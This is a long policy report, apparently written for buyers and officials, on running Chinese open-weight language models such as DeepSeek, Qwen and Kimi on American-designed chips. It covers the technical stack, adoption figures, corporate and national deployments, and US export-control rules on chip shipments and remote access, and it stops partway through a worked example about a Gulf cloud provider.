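# Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models on American Chips: Law, Cost, Dependence and the Effect on Export Controls

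## Background: why a model and its chip can come from different countries

A large language model and the chip that runs it are separate products, usually made by different companies. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of the strongest downloadable models, while American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that run them. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia can use a Chinese model on rented American chips. Inference providers, which run models on their own or rented chips and sell access to them, already run Chinese models on American chips routinely. In this report, a model's origin is the country of the laboratory that trained it, and a chip's origin is the country of the company that designed it. The factory is usually in another country. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from a research group that tracks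 the industry, reports that nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes them mainly in Taiwan.

### What is in the file, and what the chip does with it

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. A weights file is a stored copy of those numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, as the investor Tunguz noted at the time. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

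A model is open-weight if the laboratory publishes its weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for weights that are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run the model outside the developer's own app. The developer cannot recall a copy already downloaded. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its owner controls or approves. Open source is a stricter condition than open-weight because it also requires the training data and code (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

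An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic these files require. It holds the weights in fast memory. When a request arrives, software splits the text into tokens (each about three quarters of an English word) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which the chip multiplies by one table of weights after another. The last multiplication produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

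For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Most large models now use a mixture of experts design, in which only a fraction of the weights are used at any one time. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights but uses about 55 billion per token, so one token takes roughly 110 billion operations, a small amount of work for a modern chip. Memory is often the tighter limit because the whole model file has to be stored close to the processors. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would nearly fill the memory of five Nvidia B300 chips, not counting the space needed for users' text.

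### Why training and inference can happen in different places

Training takes much more computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight for every token of training text. Training a model with 55 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single Nvidia H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would need over 500 years. Twenty thousand of them would need about ten days, provided they could exchange results fast enough to act as one machine. Frontier training now takes tens of thousands of chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), and at that scale the links between chips matter about as much as the chips themselves.

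Running a finished model, called inference, requires enough chips to hold one copy. For the largest models that means a server or a rack, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. An operator that wants more capacity adds copies, which don't need to communicate with each other, so one can run in São Paulo and another in Jakarta.

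Inference can still take more computing in total than training. By the same arithmetic, the training run above takes as much computing as serving 60 trillion tokens, and a popular model can serve more than that. But inference can be split into small, separate jobs, while training requires a big cluster, which a laboratory needs only for a limited time and in few places. The trained model is a file that can be sent wherever there are chips to run it.

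### The layers between the file and the chip

Running a downloaded model as a working service requires several layers of software and equipment, some of which tie the operator to one chip maker more than others.

A model's weights file contains numbers and a description of how they fit together, but no instructions for a particular processor, so the operator is largely free to choose the chip. The number format limits this choice somewhat, because a model stored in a four-bit format runs best on chips that handle that format directly.

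The serving engine is the program that runs on the hardware, loads the model and schedules requests. The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang work with chips from several makers. Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, runs only on Nvidia chips.

The engine calls kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of the model on one type of chip. Kernels are the part of the software that depends most on the chip maker. A kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, will not run unmodified on a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend, so somebody has to write or generate another.

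The chip and the data centre around it come next. Buildings and power lines can serve any chip, but racks and networks are less flexible. Nvidia, for example, wires 72 chips into a rack so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. An operator that changes chip maker may have to replace much of that equipment as well as the chips.

None of these layers requires the laboratory and the chip designer to share a country, which leaves four combinations.

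| | American chip | Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese model** | DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on Amazon's Bedrock service | DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips, inside China |
| **American model** | Anthropic's Claude on Google's TPUs | Possible with open weights such as Amazon's Ergo; no prominent deployment |

The lower right-hand cell, American models on Chinese chips, is close to empty, probably for two reasons. The strongest American models are closed, so their owners decide where they run. An operator with Chinese chips can also choose Chinese open-weight models that score higher than American open-weight ones.

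### Who supplies each layer today

Four Chinese model families dominate the supply of open weights. DeepSeek comes from a Hangzhou start-up of the same name, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Qwen comes from the technology company Alibaba, Kimi from Moonshot AI, and GLM from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. These are the best known, but Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models openly. They found that 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories placed ahead of the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in a December 2025 ranking by user votes, though they warned that laboratories can game such rankings.

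American companies were the first to release open-weight models at scale, starting with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and many Chinese laboratories built their first models on it. Current American open models include gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron, the start-up Arcee's Trinity Large and now Ergo. The American options were improving in late 2026, so a buyer should check what is available before assuming that the best open model is Chinese.

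In chips the positions are reversed. American companies design "nearly all" deployed data-centre AI chips, as Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, wrote with Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen. The figures bear this out. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares shipments in the last quarter of 2025 by computing power, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s:

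| Designer | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 |
| Google | 976,000 |
| AMD | 226,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 |

The four American companies account for about 97% of that total. The true share is somewhat lower, because the comparison omits smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Hygon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which tracks the same five companies, also reports a range of about a factor of two for most of its estimates. Even allowing for both problems, the American companies have a large majority.

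Domestic chips made up more than half of China's own AI chip market by July 2026, though Nvidia still led in frontier training (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Chinese designers have few chips left over to export. Somala and Bye expect Huawei, the largest of them, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

American companies also own most of the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

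### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A buyer who chooses open weights usually gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement of this gap. It uses the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a composite score designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

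On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 points, a level closed models had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

These lags grow between releases. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4 and has grown by 29 days since. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the figures measure the gap between products on the market, which is what a buyer needs to know. An official who wants to know how far ahead the laboratories are should treat the figures as a minimum.

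The gap is wider in some kinds of work. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity tests alone (summarized in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put it six to seven months behind the closed leaders, which scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a similar gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models. It put the gap for most of 2025 at six to ten months.

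Benchmarks may also overstate somewhat how capable open models are. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with that. Eleven tasks at one employer are weak evidence, but the result is a good reason for buyers to test a model on their own work.

The gap shrank over time and then stopped shrinking. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* rescaled old benchmarks so that the best model of each era scores 100. On that scale, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It seems reasonable to plan for a lag of three to four months in general work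 and a longer one in cybersecurity.

### American chip controls and the aim of selling the whole stack

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the government tightened the limits in 2023. Nvidia then produced another chip for China, the H20, which the government also restricted in April 2025. Later that year the government partly loosened the rules, and in December President Donald Trump allowed sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* notes that Chinese companies had to wait several months to order the H200 and could then do so only for specific institutions and uses. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again with a rule against Chinese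 companies' remote access to advanced chips outside China.

A shortage of computing power also affected how Chinese laboratories design models. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the laboratories' preference for mixture of experts and other efficient designs to this shortage. Efficient models are cheap to serve on anybody's chips, which may be part of the reason foreign providers adopted them.

The United States promotes AI exports as well as controlling them. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export American AI as "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services and models, in the hope that countries that build on American hardware will use American models too. Bresnick sees a contradiction in this, because every data centre full of American chips can also run Chinese models, so selling chips can undercut the effort to sell models. How serious that is depends on how many customers take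 the chips but not the models, and on what the United States loses when they do.

### What a buyer and an official have to decide

A buyer considering a Chinese model on American chips can first look at who already runs one and for what. The next step is to check that the chip rules and the model's licence both allow the planned use, since either can prevent it. If they do, engineers have to get the model running on the chosen chip and confirm that it gives the answers it should. Once the model works, it is worth comparing the cost per token on each American chip, at a speed users will accept, and checking whether a Chinese chip could do the same work. Finally, the buyer can estimate how much money, time and performance it would lose by leaving the chip maker, the cloud company or the laboratory that made the model.

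Finished Chinese models can run on American hardware in third countries, so officials have to ask what chip controls still achieve. If the controls achieve less than Washington intended, officials then have to decide whether to restrict the practice, compete with it or leave it alone.

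## Where Chinese models already run on American chips

Running Chinese models on American chips is common commercial practice. More than a dozen companies outside China sell this as a service, and some large American businesses have built Chinese models into their products. The total scale is harder to establish because nobody has to report downloads, and the usual adoption figures show which models people use but not which chips the models run on.

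### Inference providers and clouds

Bresnick reports that the American inference providers Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks serve Chinese models on American chips. Their customers do not handle the weights or need a contract with the Chinese laboratory that developed the model. They send requests to the provider's servers, which can be in the United States or in other countries.

A popular model quickly attracts companies that sell access to it. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on September 10, 2026 under the MIT licence, which puts very few conditions on use, and the download page gives the commands for starting it in vLLM or SGLang. Four weeks later, a price tracker, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed 31 providers. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 14. Bresnick counted at least 16 providers headquartered outside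 China for the update DeepSeek published in October.

The numbers differ mainly because each list has its own rule for which providers to include. The list of 31 includes DeepSeek itself, Alibaba and Baidu, and lists Baseten twice. Artificial Analysis lists only the providers it tests, one of which, SiliconFlow, is Chinese. Bresnick's figure is the most useful for a buyer outside China, though it classifies providers by where they are headquartered, not by which chips they use. Nearly all of the 16 probably use American chips, because Chinese designers have so few chips to export.

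Competition between these sellers lets a customer avoid DeepSeek's own service without paying more. In the October price list, the American provider DeepInfra charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.15 and $0.60. DeepSeek was slightly cheaper only for repeated text that it had already processed and stored. Artificial Analysis found that prices for the same weights varied 5.1-fold, from about 7 cents per million tokens at DeepInfra to 37 cents for a fast version from Baseten.

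Amazon offers Chinese models through Bedrock, a service in which Amazon runs the servers and the customer only sends requests. In February 2026 it added six open-weight models, all Chinese: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and two versions of GLM 4.7. *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, advertised them as the most capable open-weight models then available, at much lower cost. This is sales copy, but it shows that a leading American cloud company was promoting Chinese models under its own name.

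Bedrock does not always offer the newest Chinese models. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a reference page on an Amazon staff domain, reports that Bedrock lacked the newest model in each of five Chinese families on August 12. Customers could call Kimi K2.5 but not K3, and DeepSeek V3.2 but not V4. They could still run all five newest models on Amazon's hardware by renting servers, including ones with Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, and installing the software themselves.

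A third Amazon product lets customers import their own weights into Bedrock, but it accepts only a fixed list of model designs, and none of the five models was on it. Even a small Qwen model of 19 gigabytes is excluded. How much work falls on a buyer's own engineers when a model "runs on AWS" therefore depends on which product is meant. The delay on Bedrock seems to have shortened since August, at least for DeepSeek. Bresnick lists Bedrock among the services offering the October update in November.

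Nvidia also helps, and it earns money from the chip whichever model the customer runs. Bresnick notes that it publishes resources for deploying open models, including several Chinese ones, on its hardware. Its help includes converted weights, such as a copy of DeepSeek's V4 Flash in NVFP4, a four-bit number format that Nvidia designed for its own recent chips. Customers with those chips can download this copy instead of converting the weights themselves. The convenience applies only to Nvidia's hardware, so a customer who later moves to another maker's chips will probably have to go back to DeepSeek's original file.

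Most Chinese models needed little adapting to run on American hardware because their developers trained them on it. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. That share may have fallen since, as Chinese chips have become more common in China.

### Companies that build on Chinese models

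The best-documented company cases come from an investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began in April 2026. The committees published a report in November that criticized the use of Chinese models. Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash gave them documents and briefings, so the public has more detail about these companies than companies normally release.

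Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb fine-tuned the summarizing model, training it further for that one task. It rents the US servers from outside providers, so the chips in them are almost certainly American.

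Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said openly in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). Chesky also called the model "fast and cheap" (Nextgov, *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). Both of Airbnb's uses are high-volume and fairly routine, so a model a few months behind the best closed ones is probably good enough, and a low price per token matters a great deal.

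Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool for writing code with AI help. It built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Kimi family, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A base model has already gone through the long first stage of training on general text, which is usually the most expensive part, so Anysphere could concentrate its own spending on making the model better at programming. The company said Composer 2 performed about as well as leading American systems at a lower cost.

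Anysphere did not at first tell customers where the base model came from. Its origin became public only after an independent developer identified the model. Programmers who chose Cursor because it was American were using a Chinese model without knowing it, and other companies' customers may be doing the same today.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, has the widest range of uses. It told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese laboratories. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company had put 25 families of Chinese models to what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning that each cost $5,000 or more to run. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory as the uses across the three companies.

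The committees do not dispute that these were sensible business decisions on price and quality. In their July letter to DoorDash, reproduced in part in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), they accept that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more room for customization. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after their report, so a company choosing today has a stronger American option than these three had.

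The three companies are not a representative sample, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb came to their attention because its chief executive publicly credited Qwen, and Anysphere's case became known because an outsider examined its product. A company that doesn't disclose that it uses a Chinese model and sells no AI product would be much harder to find.

### Countries

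National cases need more care than corporate ones, because a government can announce an AI project that never runs, and it may not use a model that is sold in its country. The four cases below range from a working service to a plan that lasted a day.

| Country | Model | Chip | Date | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen | Cerebras (American) | September 2025 | Reasoning in mathematics, science and code | Deployed as a public service |
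| Singapore | SEA-LION, in a version built on Qwen | Depends on who runs it | November 2025 | Southeast Asian languages | Published for download |
| Indonesia | DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 Coder on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's servers in Jakarta | October 2025 | Commercial cloud service | On sale; not a government project |
| Malaysia | DeepSeek | Huawei (Chinese) | 2025 | "Sovereign AI" | Announced, then retracted within a day |

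K2 Think is the clearest example of a state-backed institution running a Chinese model on American chips. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi developed it with G42, an Emirati technology company. They took an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights, trained it further to reason step by step, and served the first version on chips from Cerebras, a Californian company whose very large processors generate text quickly. The Emirates got a national model without paying for the first stage of training, and neither the Chinese nor the American supplier controlled the whole system.

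SEA-LION is a family of models from AI Singapore, a national research programme, for languages that the big laboratories serve poorly. Earlier versions used American base models from Meta and Google, before the programme switched to Qwen, a Chinese model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the use of both American and Chinese bases in Southeast Asia as a deliberate hedge against depending on either country. The switch is therefore weak evidence that Singapore has moved towards China, since the programme can choose an American base again for its next version. AI Singapore publishes the weights, so users can choose which chips to run the models on.

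Malaysia's project would not have run a Chinese model on American chips even if it had gone ahead, because its chips were also Chinese. Sharma attributes the retraction to American pressure. The episode is better evidence of the difficulty of choosing Huawei chips than of any difficulty with DeepSeek's model.

The evidence shows that Amazon sells access to Chinese models in Indonesia. AWS's *DeepSeek, OpenAI, and Qwen models available in Amazon Bedrock in additional Regions* (2025) presented the Jakarta service as a way to shorten response times and comply with rules that require data to stay in the country. An Indonesian bank or ministry could therefore use a Chinese model on an American company's servers without sending its data abroad, but the announcement names no customer that does. Customers in India and Japan have a similar option. By August 2026, Amazon offered DeepSeek V3.2 from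 eleven regions, including Mumbai, Tokyo and São Paulo.

### What the adoption figures count

The most quoted figures are download counts. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository of open models, according to the House committees' report. That repository is almost certainly Hugging Face, where most laboratories publish their weights. AI Frontiers dates the Chinese lead to September 2025, when Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models.

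Download counts are a reasonable guide to what developers are trying out, but they don't show whether anyone relies on a model. An automatic test that fetches the same small model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a provider may download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers. Bedrock's customers, for example, download nothing. The counts also cover only open-weight models, so a 41% share of downloads could mean a much smaller share of all AI use.

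Token counts are a closer measure of actual use. They usually come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a single connection to hundreds of models and forwards each request to a provider. In the week to November 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones handled 19 trillion. DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash alone accounted for 65 trillion. A year earlier, OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

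Among the top nine models, the Chinese ones had almost six times the traffic of the American ones. That ratio leaves out the other 80 trillion tokens, 38% of the total, which went to models further down the list that the ranking doesn't divide by country. The six Chinese models had about 53% of all traffic on the platform, down from roughly 61% the week before, so a single week's figure should not carry much weight.

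OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. They can change models by editing one line of code, and they are probably more sensitive to price than most buyers. The count also leaves out requests sent directly to an AI lab, use through the big cloud providers, models on private servers and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. These omissions bias the result in both directions, since they exclude Airbnb's use of Qwen as well as most use of ChatGPT and Claude. The omitted use of ChatGPT and Claude is probably much larger, in which case OpenRouter's count overstates the Chinese share of all AI use.

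The models rank differently by spending on the platform. Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, a Chinese-language report on the same week, found that Anthropic's Claude models led in most categories of paid work. In code writing, which accounts for 16% of all spending on the platform, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10%, and the DeepSeek model that led the token ranking came sixth with 5%. Much of the Chinese lead in tokens therefore consists of cheap tokens, though Kimi's second place shows that some customers also pay for Chinese models for demanding work.

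None of these figures shows which chips were used. OpenRouter can forward a DeepSeek request to a provider in China or California, and its ranking counts the tokens the same way. Citing the 111 trillion tokens as traffic on American chips therefore requires an assumption, which is sound for requests served outside China but may not be for the rest.

The claim that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models has the weakest basis. It comes from remarks in 2025 by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, about start-ups that were already using open-weight models. Casado later clarified that perhaps 20 to 30% of start-ups used open-weight models, and that about 80% of those probably used Chinese ones, which works out to 16 to 24% of all start-ups. Even this lower estimate is one investor's impression of the companies that sought funding, and it is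 more than a year old.

Private deployments are the largest gap in all of these statistics, and spending data can't fill it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use doesn't appear in any developer's sales. Running the models can also cost very little. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries took 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 1.65 billion tokens a day. That would cost about $120 a day at DeepInfra's current average price for V4.1 Flash, which is a different model from Airbnb's. Someone checking a large company's bills could easily miss a sum that small, so officials who want to know how common the practice is would have to ask companies which models they run.

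## Checking whether the chip rules and the model licence allow it

A company outside China can usually run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips without breaking US export law. The chip controls depend on where the chips go and who uses their computing power, not on where the model was made. Problems are more likely to come from the buyer's location, its customers, a promise it made to get the chips, or the terms attached to the model. A buyer should first check whether the chips can legally be shipped to it, because the other checks matter only if it can get them.

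### Where the chips may go

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. The newest version, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but BIS can still change it after considering public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because a presidential order changed the government's term.

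US law covers these chips even though most come from factories in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with certain American technology or equipment needs the same permission as one shipped from the United States. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the rule to advanced chips bound for "any location worldwide". The November rule keeps that scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

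Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the ones that matter most here are these:

| Destination | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and the other countries in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo | Yes |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Yes |
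| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, since November 19, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Most other countries, such as Germany and Japan | Usually no, but the recipient's ownership and customers can trigger the requirement |

Group D:5 had 22 members in January 2025, including Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Cambodia, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS sometimes changes the groups, so an exporter has to check the current list. The chip controls have covered the Gulf states since 2023, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

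BIS added the five countries in the third row because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning chips might end up with someone who could not have bought them directly. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement also covers transfers within each of the five, so a Malaysian company that buys used servers from another Malaysian company may need a US licence.

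The main condition of the exclusion for American companies is monthly reporting (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exclusion lets Amazon keep adding chips to its data centres in Jakarta and São Paulo without a licence for each shipment, while an Indonesian bank that wants the same chips in its own building has to apply for a licence. Renting from an American cloud is therefore now the easier way to run a Chinese model in these five countries. The exclusion applies only to the five, so an American company still needs a licence for the Emirates.

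Even a buyer with a good case for a licence may have to wait. Nvidia told its partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of reporting by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business was probably for Chinese customers, whom the rule is meant to stop, but a halt on whole countries also affects local buyers. Shipments already on their way on November 19 can be completed until December 21 if they meet certain conditions.

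Ownership can matter as much as location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that advanced chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a licence wherever that company operates. The rule dates from November 2023, but exporters had started to ask whether it still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a licence even if a German company there does not, and it is unlikely to get one. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, BIS reviews applications to export chips such as the H200 to China case by case if the applicant meets certain conditions, but presumes that it will refuse applications to supply Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

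A buyer that only rents servers or pays by the token exports nothing and can leave these checks to its provider. It should still ask whether the provider has the licences it needs, because the provider cannot add capacity if it cannot import more chips.

### The weights are outside US export control

The November rule also formally ended the one US export control on model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and limited how many most countries could import. The standard limit was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips by Perkins Coie's estimate. (TPP, total processing performance, is the measure of chip power in the US rules.)

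The Diffusion Rule also created a control on model weights, but it covered only "certain advanced closed-weight" models, so it never applied to published models such as DeepSeek's. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and lawyers were unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removes the classification for model weights, along with several exceptions to the chip licences.

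This changes little for a buyer of Chinese open weights, but it does help a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model and keeps the result private. That company has technically made a closed model. If the model was large enough, its lawyers might have worried about sending the file to a data centre abroad, but they no longer need to worry about that control.

### Who may use the chips

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy American chips could usually rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips could stay in Malaysia, for example, while only the results went to China. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that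 the US government was mapping these legal rentals after the release of Kimi K3. BIS issued its interim final rule on remote access in November, after US officials came to suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips.

The new control, § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. BIS will decide applications case by case. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, including Norway and Malaysia, and American cloud companies abroad are not exempt.

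A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, according to the regulations on licence applications reproduced by CustomsMobile.

| Chip | Eight-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP per chip | Most chips that stay within 12,000,000 TPP |
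|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |

Perkins Coie's estimate for the old country limits works out to 15,800 per chip, which agrees with the H100 figure. Repeating the calculation with speeds from Nvidia's brochures can double the result, because the brochures often list a speed that a chip reaches only when it can skip half the numbers. The export rules use the lower speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, since it differs mainly in its memory.

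A Chinese laboratory could run about 20 copies of Kimi K3 on 333 B200s. The model's 1.4 terabytes would nearly fill the memory of eight B200s, so the laboratory would probably spread each copy over sixteen. But the training run that would take 20,000 H100s about ten days would take 757 H100s about 250 days.

Several details matter to anyone who runs a data centre:

- **Linked sites count together.** If an operator networks several data centres so that they share work and data as one system, their chips go into a single total. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.
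- **A later change of use counts.** Chips that arrived legally for local customers need a new licence before the operator gives Chinese companies more than the threshold. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original import.
- **Mixing American parts into a foreign product doesn't help.** Many US export rules stop applying when the American share of a foreign-made product is small enough. This one has no such minimum.
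- **The operator has to know its customers.** BIS expects data centres and exporters to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. In US export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so it is risky not to ask.

BIS describes the threshold in terms of "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so it is not entirely clear whether two Chinese customers with 200 B200s each (14.4 million TPP combined) count together or separately. The word "aggregate" suggests they count together, and a careful operator would add them up.

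"Commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, are exempt. A Chinese shopping app can therefore rent American chips abroad to rank its products. The exemption covers only this use, so the same app would need to count chips it rents for a chatbot.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That wording is odd because it covers an operator's future purchases but leaves open what happens to the chips it already has. In May, BIS told operators acting in good faith that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using their chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of past rentals "significant but contestable". Operators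 with Chinese customers above the threshold need legal advice before February, and their other customers have reason to ask what the operator plans to do.

### A Gulf cloud that serves Kimi K3 and then rents to its developer

Suppose a cloud company in Abu Dhabi wants 1,000 B200s. It needs a US licence for the shipment because of its location. It gets one and uses 400 of the chips to offer Kimi K3 to people and businesses in the Emirates. Those 400 chips total 14.4 million TPP, which is above the 12 million threshold in § 744.24, but the threshold counts only computing power supplied to companies from China and the other listed countries. The customers are local, so the count is zero and § 744.24 does not apply.

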